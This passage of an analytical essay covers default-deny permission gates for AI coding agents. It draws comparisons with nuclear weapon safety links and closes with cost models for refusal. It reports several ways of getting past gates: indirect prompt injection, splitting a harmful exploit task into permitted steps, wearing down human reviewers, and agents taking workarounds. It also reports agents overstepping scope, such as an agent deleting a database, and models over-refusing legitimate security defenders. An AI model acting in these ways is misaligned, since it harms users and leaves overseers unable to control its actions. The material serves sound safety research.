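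OpenAI's *Hooks* describes a similar weakness in Codex. A hook can return "ask" to have a person review the call, but Codex does not yet support this reply, so it reports an error and continues the call. Claude Code does support it, so someone who moved a guard script from Claude Code to Codex could lose the protection.

Codex also skips new or changed hooks until the user reviews them, except for hooks that an organisation manages centrally. This default-deny rule protects users from malicious hooks, but it also means that changing a guard's definition disables the guard until someone approves the new version. In the meantime, the actions it was guarding may be allowed by default.

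### What a fail-closed gate does in an outage

Claude Code's auto mode generally fails closed, so if its classifier gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code does not run that action automatically. According to Anthropic's error reference, the agent can usually retry after a few seconds and can keep reading files in the meantime. When Anthropic's servers do the reviewing, Claude Code ends the agent's turn after ten responses in a row without a verdict. Before version 2.1.280, it kept denying the actions without ending the turn.

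The drawback is false holds. Before version 2.1.216, an expired login could cause auto mode to deny every action it checked until the login was renewed. On Amazon's cloud service, a customer whose account lacks access to the classifier model gets a denial on every attempt. Nothing dangerous happens in these cases, but the agent can't do any useful work that needs the classifier, so one left running overnight could achieve very little.

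Some of these failures have a fallback. If a conversation is too long for the classifier and Claude Code can't shorten it, Claude Code asks the user to approve or deny the action in an interactive session. This keeps the gate closed by default but lets the action run if the user approves it. In an unattended session there may be nobody to ask, in which case the action does not run.

It also helps to tell an agent why its action did not run. OpenAI's Codex reports a reviewer's timeout separately from a denial and tells the agent that a timeout does not prove the action is dangerous. After a denial, it tells the agent not to seek the same result through a workaround. An agent that confused the two might abandon a safe action or keep retrying a forbidden one.

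Auto mode has at least one exception to failing closed. An agent can hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent, and the classifier reviews the subagent's work before the main agent reads its report. If the classifier is unavailable for this review, the main agent gets the report anyway, with a note to verify the work. This is less serious than running an unreviewed command, because the subagent's actions have already gone through the usual checks. But the report may contain text that influences what the main agent does next.

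### Strong links and weak links

Nuclear weapons are an extreme case of this problem. A weapon must work when the proper authority orders its use but must not detonate if the aircraft carrying it crashes and burns. Much of the public literature on how American designers handle this comes from Sandia National Laboratories, which develops the weapons' safety devices.

In the 1950s, nuclear weapon designers relied on switches that ran on the aircraft's 28-volt power supply. Instead of building a device to keep the weapon safe in an accident, they assumed that a fire would melt soldered joints and break the circuits, and that a short circuit would disable the weapon. In *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, Plummer and Greenwood (1998) say some of these assumptions had no technical basis. A short circuit could instead cause further damage with unpredictable results.

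American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused even a partial nuclear detonation. Some of these accidents resembled a real attack. In 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, two bombs fell, and one bomb's parachute opened. A switch that responds to falling responds the same way whether the crew drops the bomb or it falls out of a broken aircraft. Sandia National Laboratories traces its use of strong links and weak links to the accidents of the 1950s and 1960s, and names the B61-5 of 1977 as the first weapon with the enhanced safety design.

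In this design, a barrier around the parts needed for a detonation keeps out the energy that could set them off. The strong link, a rugged mechanical lock that forms part of the barrier, opens only when it receives a unique signal. *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons* (1992) describes the signal's purpose as communicating intent in a form that accidents are very unlikely to reproduce. Sandia Lab News (2013) compares one missile's firing system to a vault, with a separate signal for each of its two strong links.

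The signal is a pattern of pulses, often with 24 steps. If each step had two equally likely values, there would be

$$2^{24} = 16{,}777{,}216$$

possible patterns, and one random attempt would have about a one-in-17-million chance of success. A million independent attempts would have a chance of about 6%, which is why it matters that most strong links allow only one try. A wrong pattern jams the lock, and further signals cannot open or reset it. Electrical faults aren't really random, so engineers also analyse the patterns to make sure that natural sources are unlikely to produce them. A weapon usually has two strong links of different types, so that one kind of fault is less likely to open both.

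The weak link covers accidents that are severe enough to destroy the barrier. It is a part that the weapon needs in order to detonate, and designers make it fail early. A common choice is the capacitor that stores energy for the detonators, built from materials that melt at a relatively low temperature. In a jet-fuel fire, the capacitor should stop working permanently before the barrier or strong link gives way. In symbols, the requirement is

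$$t_{\text{weak}} < t_{\text{barrier}}$$

where each $t$ is the time until that part fails. If the capacitor fails after 10 minutes and the barrier after 30, the weapon is already inoperable when energy can get in.

This works only if the parts are exposed to much the same conditions. In the first generation of strong links, the capacitor that served as the weak link was not always nearby, and Plummer and Greenwood say a local hot spot could damage the strong link first. In a fire, the weak link could therefore still be working after the strong link had failed.

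Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, gives the wider design rule that safety-critical features should be passive, fail-safe and verifiable. The United States requires the chance of premature detonation to be no greater than one in a million per accident. Donnell says the design should be safe even in an accident that nobody specifically planned for. Default-deny gates have a similar aim with unforeseen tool calls, but the weapon design also covers damage to the lock.

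### Which parts software can copy

The unlikely release signal is fairly easy to copy. An approval could be a cryptographically signed message that names one exact tool call, expires quickly and works only once, which a crash would be extremely unlikely to produce. Claude Code's hooks do nearly the reverse by default, because a script usually has to return a particular code to block a call, and most accidental failures let the call continue. Setting `onFailure` to "block" corrects much of this. Even then, a script can run without checking anything and exit with code 0, so the success signal is still easier to produce by accident than a strong link's pattern.

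Some approvals in current systems already apply only to one specific action. In Codex, a user can approve one denied action for a single retry, and the reviewer still checks the retry. Claude Code can deny a call if a hook changed it after the server reviewed it.

A signal that is unlikely to occur by chance protects against accidents better than against theft. The token at PocketOS was extremely hard to guess, but that made no difference once the agent found it. A system that requires signed approval must also prevent the agent from reading the signing key or reaching the tool by another route.

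Software has no melting point, so engineers would have to build a weak link deliberately. One way is to give the agent's tools a credential that expires after a minute unless the gate renews it. If the gate crashed, the agent would lose access within a minute, even if it had found a way around the gate. The protection would fail if the agent could renew the credential itself or had a longer-lasting one, because its access would then no longer depend on the gate.

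A jammed strong link is harder to copy in an ordinary product. Claude Code stops after ten responses without a verdict, but the user can restart the count by sending another message. That is reasonable when the cause is usually a poor connection. Requiring a lengthy reset after every failed check would make the product very hard to use, but it might suit an agent that could do more harm than one working in a project folder.

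Software is at least easier to test than weapons. Donnell notes that checking whether real hardware can survive an accident often destroys it, and that no number of such tests could cover every possible accident. A developer can crash a software gate thousands of times, cut its connection or delete its script, and see whether the tool call runs. But an update or a newly installed program can change how a gate fails, whereas a material's melting temperature stays the same. Developers would need to repeat the tests whenever the software around the gate changes.

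### When stopping is not enough

Failing closed helps only if the system can stop in a safe state. A weapon in a burning aircraft can, because nobody needs it to work. Donnell defines an accident environment as one in which the weapon should remain safe but need not remain fully reliable.

A reactor is a harder case because stopping the chain reaction does not stop the heat from radioactive decay, which is about 6–7% of full power immediately after shutdown. At Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, the operating reactors shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but they still needed active cooling to stay safe. The tsunami then disabled the power for that cooling, and the fuel in three of them melted.

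For most coding tasks, a blocked command leaves the files as they were, which is usually a safe place to stop. An agent halfway through moving a database may have no safe place to stop, so a gate that fails closed at that point also needs a way to finish the move or undo it.

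## How a working gate lets the wrong action through

A gate can let a harmful action through while every part of it works. Railway's check on the PocketOS deletion worked as designed, and the database was still deleted. In other cases the gate misreads a permission, an attacker forges one, or a reviewer stops reading the requests. A harmful plan can also pass when it is split into smaller steps, and later training can weaken a model's own refusals.

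### Permission that does not cover the action

In early tests, auto mode's classifier missed 17% of 52 real overstepping actions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger, such as a force push or a deletion, but had wrongly treated the action as authorised by the user. For example, one user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), which does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic calls material that can be mistaken for consent "approval-shaped evidence". It tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data to outsiders, perhaps because those cases contained less that looked like consent.

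Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *Measuring the Permission Gate* by making the tasks deliberately ambiguous. They gave Claude Code 128 system-maintenance tasks, such as deleting old files, in which the user's aim was clear but the limits were not. Auto mode let through 81% of the out-of-scope actions. Some never reached the classifier, because the agent could often get the same result by editing a file instead of running a command, and auto mode doesn't review most edits to files inside the project. But the classifier also missed 70% of the out-of-scope actions it did review.

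In November 2026, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*) ran the same 128 tasks on newer versions of three products, including Alibaba's Qwen Code. They then resubmitted the recorded actions to the checkers, adding to each request a sentence stating which items the agent could change.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved | Authorised actions blocked | Out-of-scope actions approved with the limits stated |
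|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) | 8% |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 20–26% |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) | 20% |

None of the three products blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than authorised ones. These figures don't show how the products rank against each other, because each checker judged only its own agent's actions.

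The last column suggests that much of what looked like bad judgement was missing evidence. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files linked to a range of tickets. The answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own files, a limit that wasn't in the request. The added sentences came from the answer key, though, so they were complete and correct, which a hurried user's instructions often won't be.

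Using a stronger model as the checker did not make up for the missing rule. Codex missed 82 of the 84 actions instead of 77, and Qwen Code missed 26 of 35 instead of 25. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to one, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. Its gate failed closed, and it also blocked many more harmless actions.

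Some errors remained even when the rule was available. Codex's checker rates how well the user has authorised an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In one run with the limits stated, it approved 16 of the 30 actions it had rated as poorly authorised but only medium risk. Its explanations mostly mentioned that the action was small or reversible, which is a reason to worry less about a mistake but doesn't show that the user authorised the action.

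In the look-away task described earlier, the wrong eye movement can also be selected when the circuit has no fault. Haiku's false answer about Karpathy's paper was similar, because a familiar name was enough to trigger an answer even though the model lacked the fact.

### Instructions planted by an attacker

The PDF attack on the research assistant was a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker hides in something an agent will read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

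Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, measured the problem by inviting the public to compete at attacking 13 models in 41 scenarios. In each scenario, the attacker controlled one piece of text that the agent would encounter. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final reply. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

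The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation so far and knew which action to aim for, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

The competition tested the models without a permission gate. Auto mode adds a gate and a separate detector, called a probe, that scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspicious text.

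Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 injection scenarios ten times each on Claude Code and Codex. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But auto mode explains little of that result, because only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with the permission checks bypassed. The gate made a clearer difference in Codex, where automatic review reduced the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so attackers who could practise on the current ones might do better.

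Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted that auto mode was better than constant approval requests but wanted more independent confirmation. Willison worried about a malicious software package presented as a routine step in project setup. Installing packages is ordinary work for a coding agent, so the harmful request may look the same as a legitimate one.

A gate's decisions also depend on what it counts as permission. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* had the checker rely on labels that the model could not rewrite, while auto mode's classifier relies on the user's messages. When *Ajar* (2026) put the instruction to make a call in the user's message, auto mode allowed every call presented to it. That is partly how the product should work, since users are entitled to direct their own agents. But a user who pastes in a stranger's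 text may give that text the same authority.

The brain's gate rarely receives evidence faked by an intelligent adversary. An anglerfish's lure is fake evidence of food, but the anglerfish can't redesign it after each failure the way someone writing prompt injections can.

### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt has the same probability $p$ of getting through, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

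$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A gate that wrongly releases one attempt in a thousand will fail at least once in 1,000 attempts with probability $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%. An attacker needs only 693 attempts for an even chance of getting one through.

The formula tends to overstate the attacker's chances because real attempts are not independent. The Opus 4.5 figures below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5. The tests differed, so not all the rows are comparable.

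| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, varied tasks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, varied tasks | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, coding tasks | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% (13 of 40 scenarios) |

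The likely reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works half the time on one task in ten and never on the other nine. The average success rate is 5%, so the formula predicts that at least one of 100 attempts will almost always succeed. In fact, this is true for only one task in ten, though anyone who uses the agent for that task is still exposed.

The formula also doesn't account for learning, so an attacker who improves with each failure could succeed more often than it predicts. Dziemian and colleagues found little sign of this. For every model, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the competition.

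A second gate helps most when it fails on different actions from the first. Two independent gates that each miss 1% of harmful actions together miss

$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001$$

or 0.01%. Now suppose that a tenth of each gate's failures are shared, so that both gates miss the same actions. The shared failures let through 0.1% on their own, and the total is

$$0.001 + 0.009^2 = 0.001081$$

or about 0.11%. Sharing a tenth of the failures makes the pair nearly eleven times as leaky.

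Auto mode keeps its two layers apart by hiding tool outputs from the classifier. An instruction injected there may fool the agent, but the classifier never reads it. The classifier doesn't see Claude's explanations either, so the agent can't persuade it to approve a bad call. But the classifier may then lack information it needs. For example, when an agent cancels a computing job by its number, the owner's name may appear only in an earlier tool output. In a common test procedure with nine models, Yang and colleagues found that checkers with clear rules approved 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they couldn't see tool outputs and 4% when they could.

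The probes seem to catch a good share of what the model misses. In the Opus 5 coding test, they reduced successful attempts from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 13 to 4. They would not help with the unstated rules in Yang and colleagues' tasks, because any gate that reads the same incomplete request would miss those rules too.

### Approval out of habit or haste

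Many gates hand the hardest cases to a person, who may not look at them closely. Anthropic tested this with 1,053 professional testers working on coding tasks in a practice environment. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. This drop is the clearest sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop checking requests because they have approved so many. The overall refusal rate is harder to interpret because the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a live database, and because Anthropic was evaluating its own product. Ordinary users of Claude Code reject 39% of the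 plans it presents, so they do examine some requests.

Setting rules in advance should avoid the problem, because people can think about them before the requests begin. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action, another let a model review the actions, and a third chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

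The group that set rules in advance blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than the group that judged every action. Its participants had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which only postponed most of the decisions. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked.

Yan's figures imply that people who judged every action blocked roughly 60% of the overreach, far more than Anthropic's testers did. One possible reason is that more than a third of the actions in Yan's data were bad, while the testers saw a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones. People may be reasonably good at spotting overreach when they expect it, but an agent that nearly always behaves well gives them little reason to.

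Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when in a hurry. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader might have approved it.

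Sending more actions to a reviewer can therefore make a system less safe, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from a model of a reviewer who tires. Anthropic's refusal rates give a rough idea of the effect. Suppose an agent attempts 40 dangerous actions. If a selective gate sends 30 of them to a fresh reviewer who refuses 17%, they stop about five. If the gate sends all 40, mixed with hundreds of harmless requests, to a tired reviewer who refuses 5%, they stop two.

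Attackers could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Google DeepMind's work on possible attacks that would wear reviewers down or show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

The snail's hunger and extra dopamine are neural counterparts of urgency. Extra dopamine makes every action easier to release, and a reviewer in a hurry is similarly indiscriminate about what to approve.

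### Harmless steps that add up to harm

A gate that judges actions one at a time can approve every step of a plan that it would refuse as a whole. If it allows any payment up to $100, an agent can send $1,000 in ten payments. The gate can prevent this by keeping a running total and refusing the next payment $x_n$ unless

$$x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n \leq B$$

where $B$ is the budget for the whole task. This works because payments can be added up. It is much harder to total the risk of reading a document, summarising it and sharing a link.

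According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, outside testers at Trajectory Labs used this weakness against the model. They spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to get it to reproduce attacks on known software vulnerabilities. The safeguards blocked requests that stated the objective. In ten sessions, the testers instead split the task into requests that Anthropic's policy allows individually, such as fixing a flaw or explaining how a type of flaw works, and never showed the model the target or the overall aim.

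Four of those ten sessions produced a working attack, but only with help from a less capable model, which supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced comparable results on their own, so the practical harm was probably small.

The method is still a problem for gates in general, because no single request contained enough evidence to justify refusing it. Reviewing the whole conversation would help only if it contained the whole plan. In one session, the testers spread the work over several fresh conversations. The second model was also outside Anthropic's safeguards, so even a gate with a complete record of its own approvals would have had no record of the steps carried out there.

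### Refusals weakened by later training

Later training can unintentionally weaken a model's refusals. Anthropic tests each new model on clearly harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without Anthropic's production safeguards, Fable 5.1 gave harmful responses 5.33% of the time, compared with 2.91% for the earlier Mythos 5.

Fable 5.1 also scored lower than Opus 5, and most of that difference was in requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request but then give related practical details. In one case, it would not give an injection dose but explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic grades this test strictly, and many of the responses that failed also discouraged drug use.

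This is only indirect evidence of erosion. Anthropic compared two releases, which may have differed in many ways, and did not identify the training that caused the decline. A controlled test would measure one model before and after a known round of training. Customers who train a model further on their own examples could cause a larger change, especially if none of those examples gives the model a reason to refuse. The obstacle reflex of the e-puck robots described earlier weakened in a similar way when evolution rewarded only time spent on food.

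An outer layer can hide the decline or make up for it. Fable 5.1 scored 99.53% on Anthropic's chat site, which gives the model extra standing instructions. This was almost the same as its predecessor's score. Retraining a model does not change fixed permission rules outside it, but it might change a learned classifier, so a new version needs the same tests as any other change to the gate.

### Whether default-deny only moves the risk

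If no action can happen without a release signal, attackers will target that signal. On this view, default-deny moves the risk without reducing it, because a gate is no safer than the easiest way to get an approval. At PocketOS, the agent found a valid token. The checkers in three products approved most out-of-scope actions when the user's request was vague, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Default-deny could even increase the risk if people trust the gate and give the agent more access than they otherwise would. Many useful agents also need the shell, which defeats the purpose of a short list of allowed actions.

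Supporters of default-deny accept that it shifts risk to the permitted actions, but argue that the risk is easier to defend against there. Nobody can list every way an agent might do harm, and an attacker needs to find only one that a blocklist omits. An engineer can read a list of six permitted actions in full, examine how each might go wrong, write exact rules for it and log every use. The list also blocks unforeseen actions automatically.

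There is good evidence that exact rules help. Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, tested how well models caught violations of 28 rules in 2,643 synthetic tool calls. When each rule came with examples and counterexamples showing where it applied, all 23 available models caught more violations, with gains of 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 21 of them raised fewer false alarms. In Yang and colleagues' study, stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. The agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 reruns, and the share of Claude Code's tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94%. But these results support clear rules of any kind, so a list of prohibitions would benefit from clarity too.

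Written rules still need something to enforce them, because how well they work depends on the model that reads them. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) compared how coding agents behaved at four boundaries under the same rules file. Claude Code stopped at a refused connection in all 15 runs, while most of the incidents came from one agent, OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. An external gate can apply the same rule to every model.

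The two sides can be compared with a simple calculation. Let $u$ be the share of harmful attempts that a list of prohibitions fails to cover, and let $q$ be the share that obtain a false release under default-deny. If the list of prohibitions catches everything it covers, default-deny lets through less harm when

$$q < u$$

Out of 1,000 harmful attempts, a blocklist that misses 10% lets through 100. A default-deny gate with a 2% false-release rate lets through 20, but one with a 54% rate, like Claude Code's on the vague requests, lets through 540.

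An intelligent attacker can raise both $u$ and $q$. Against a list of prohibitions, the attacker only has to choose a harm that isn't on the list to push $u$ towards 1. The attacker has to forge or steal the release signal, or find a harmful use for an action that is already permitted, to push $q$ towards 1.

Relocating the risk therefore helps when the permitted actions are narrow and an attacker can't reach the evidence for releasing them. The research assistant described earlier comes close to meeting both conditions. The sceptics are right about a coding agent that has a shell, a vague request and a user who approves everything, because almost any action can then be released. Many agents fall somewhere in between. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. An attacker might still forge an approval for such an agent, but the released action could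 do little damage.

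## What holding back costs

An agent without access to data or tools can do little damage but also little work. The same trade-off applies to each action a gate controls, because blocking a harmless action also blocks any good it would do. Akinesia in Parkinson's disease is an extreme example, in which someone intends to move and can't. How strict a gate should be depends on how much harm it prevents and how much help it withholds.

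### Deriving the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that an action is harmful, $H$ the cost of letting a harmful action through, and $W$ the cost of blocking a harmless one. On average, releasing the action costs $pH$ and blocking it costs $(1-p)W$. Release is therefore better when

$$pH < (1-p)W$$

which rearranges to

$$p < \frac{W}{W+H}$$

If $H$ is 99 times $W$, the threshold is 1%, so the gate should block an action even if it is 98% likely to be harmless. The earlier choice between default-allow and default-deny for unforeseen actions followed the same rule.

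The threshold rises as withholding does more harm. Suppose $H$ is 990 and $W$ is 10, so the threshold is 1%. A parent then asks whether the number of tablets a child has just swallowed is dangerous. The same facts could help a poisoner, so $H$ stays at 990, but a refusal could delay treatment. The threshold becomes 10% if that raises $W$ to 110, and 50% if it raises $W$ to 990.

The basal ganglia release an action according to need, KAIJU's ceiling depends on possible damage, and this rule uses both. But $W$ measures how much people lose by not getting help, and an agent's own drive to finish its task is poor evidence of that. Attackers can also claim to be in a hurry, and a gate that accepted every such claim would give them an easy way to raise its threshold.

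### Refusing people who defend computer systems

Withholding help can do a lot of harm in computer security. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 requests that student teams made to language models while defending live systems against professional attackers in a competition. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of requests for help with hardening a system (closing off its weaknesses) and 34.3% of those about analysing malware. They refused no requests about reading logs.

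Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest. They refused students who said they were authorised 21.8% of the time, and those who didn't 11.6% of the time. Removing the claims of authority from the same tasks lowered the first rate to 13.7%. Suspicion of these claims is understandable in a chat, where a model can't check them and attackers make them too, but it leaves honest defenders with no good way to explain their requests. Auto mode's classifier tends to make the opposite mistake and find permission where the user gave none.

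The rates are out of date because the three models came out in 2024. The researchers also detected refusals by matching text patterns, and they counted vague advice as a refusal. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that its classifiers block far less defensive coding work than Fable 5's did, though still more than Opus 5's do.

Campbell and colleagues also point out that attackers can use models without safeguards, while defenders inside organisations often can't. This affects both sides of the formula. $H$ should include only the extra harm that an answer makes possible, which is small if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. A defender who has no alternative loses the full benefit of the answer when the model refuses.

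### How often models refuse harmless requests

Researchers measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, with prompts that only look dangerous. The XSTest benchmark, for example, includes a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Another benchmark, OR-Bench, covers ten sensitive categories. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a typical scoring method, in which an AI judge labels each reply as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal. Both kinds of refusal count against the model.

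*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports an August 2026 test of six models on 7,664 prompts from ten public collections. Two AI judges from other companies graded each reply, and a reply counted as a refusal only if both agreed. The table gives the percentage refused. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so a high figure there is desirable.

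| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, with classifier blocks | 1.6 | 23.6 | 28.7 | 94.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

XSTest is now too easy to separate these models. On the harder sets, models that refused more harmful requests mostly refused more harmless ones too. Gemini 3 Flash is an exception, refusing more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones than GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's 71.2% refusal rate excludes replies that gave only a watered-down version of what the user wanted, which the judges labeled separately, so Sol did not necessarily help fully with the rest.

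Repeating a harmless prompt that a model has refused seldom gets an answer. Jordan put each refused prompt to the same model four more times, and most models answered at least once for only about a tenth of the prompts. This estimate is rough because it depends on how one counts replies that the judges disagreed about.

Opus 5's figures combine refusals by a separate classifier and by the model itself. On OR-Bench-Hard, the classifier stopped 17.4% of the prompts, and the model refused another 6.2%. The classifier therefore accounted for nearly three-quarters of the over-refusal, which a test of the model alone would have missed.

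In Anthropic's own test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, which leaves out the classifiers, Fable 5.1 refused none through the API and Opus 5 refused 0.09%. On Anthropic's chat site, standing instructions made Fable 5.1 safer on harmful requests but raised its refusal rate on harmless ones to 0.34%. Anthropic found a similar trade-off in coding with Sonnet 5, which refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

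### False positives from deployed classifiers

A classifier's false-positive rate is the share of harmless requests it blocks. In Jordan's results, Opus 5's classifier blocked 517 of the 5,914 prompts the benchmarks' makers had labelled harmless, which implies a rate of 8.7%. The rate in ordinary use should be much lower, because few people write prompts that look as suspicious as these. Auto mode's classifier, for example, blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

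When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions. That figure includes sessions the classifiers were right to interrupt, so it is not a false-positive rate. But if nearly all sessions are harmless, the safeguards interrupted at most about 5% of the harmless ones. Because this is an average over all users, a biologist might still have been interrupted constantly.

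According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. In the formula, blocking a request that has a one-in-a-million chance of being harmful makes sense only if $H$ is about a million times $W$. That ratio is conceivable when the potential harm is a biological weapon and the loss is an unanswered homework question. Anthropic also argues that the broad block reduced the total loss from withholding, since perfecting the classifier first would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

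Anthropic blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, and calls these a safety margin. In August it narrowed this margin, which cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Users could then get more help with lab results, symptoms and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered the classifier, so the model remained unsuitable for professional drug development. In these fields, knowledge that helps people develop medicines can also help them cause harm. The blood-pressure drug captopril, for instance, came from research on snake venom components that make blood pressure crash.

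Some users also pay for blocked requests. As of September 2026, Anthropic charges for certain requests that its classifiers stop before any output, including those stopped by the biology classifier. It says it charges in these categories because its false-positive rates are lowest there. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks. It makes repeated attempts to get past a classifier more expensive, but honest users whose requests are wrongly blocked pay it too.

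### Moving the threshold or telling requests apart

A gate can block fewer harmless requests either by being loosened, which risks letting more harmful ones through, or by distinguishing the two more accurately. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that directly adjusting a model's tendency to refuse mostly changes how much it refuses, without making it better at choosing what to refuse.

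Researchers identified directions in a model's internal state for 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of incomplete questions and of requests that assume the model has a body. Many of the directions were quite different from one another. The researchers then added each direction to the internal state of three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters and tested the models on 200 prompts, half of them harmful. They had chosen the prompts so that each model normally refused half the harmful ones and half the harmless ones, so its accuracy began at 50%.

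With a strong enough push, the models refused nearly everything. Gemma 2 9B, pushed along the main safety direction, refused all 100 harmful prompts and all 100 harmless ones. Across all 33 combinations of model and direction, accuracy stayed between 47.5% and 53.5%. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording: one direction produced moral objections, and another short expressions of confusion.

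These figures come from pushes so strong that one direction could do little better than another. But Joad and colleagues also saw the two refusal rates rise together as they increased the strength, in all three models. This is like raising $b$ in the earlier toy formula for refusal, where $b$ is the push towards refusing that applies to every request. Larger models may have mechanisms that are easier to separate.

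Training can be more selective than a uniform push toward or away from refusal. In *Refuse without Refusal*, which Joad and colleagues cite, Kim and Kim (2026) trained models on the reasons for refusing instead of stock refusal phrases. The models then refused fewer harmless requests and remained safe on harmful ones. Anthropic's August update was apparently a similar improvement. The company rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, retrained it, and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. The announcement doesn't include miss rates from before and after, so it is hard to tell how much of the 85% came from better judgement and how much from a looser threshold.

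### Answers between yes and no

A partial answer can be better than either a full answer or a refusal. Suppose that $H$ is 99 times $W$, and that a partial answer prevents 90% of the harm while keeping 80% of the benefit. Its expected cost is

$$0.1\,pH + 0.2\,(1-p)W$$

The table gives the expected cost of each choice as a multiple of $W$.

| Probability of harm | Full answer | Partial answer | Refusal |
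|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 19.80 | 2.14 | 0.80 |

Here the partial answer is best when the probability of harm is between about 0.2% and 7.5%. These two thresholds replace the single one, and the doubtful requests near the old threshold gain the most.

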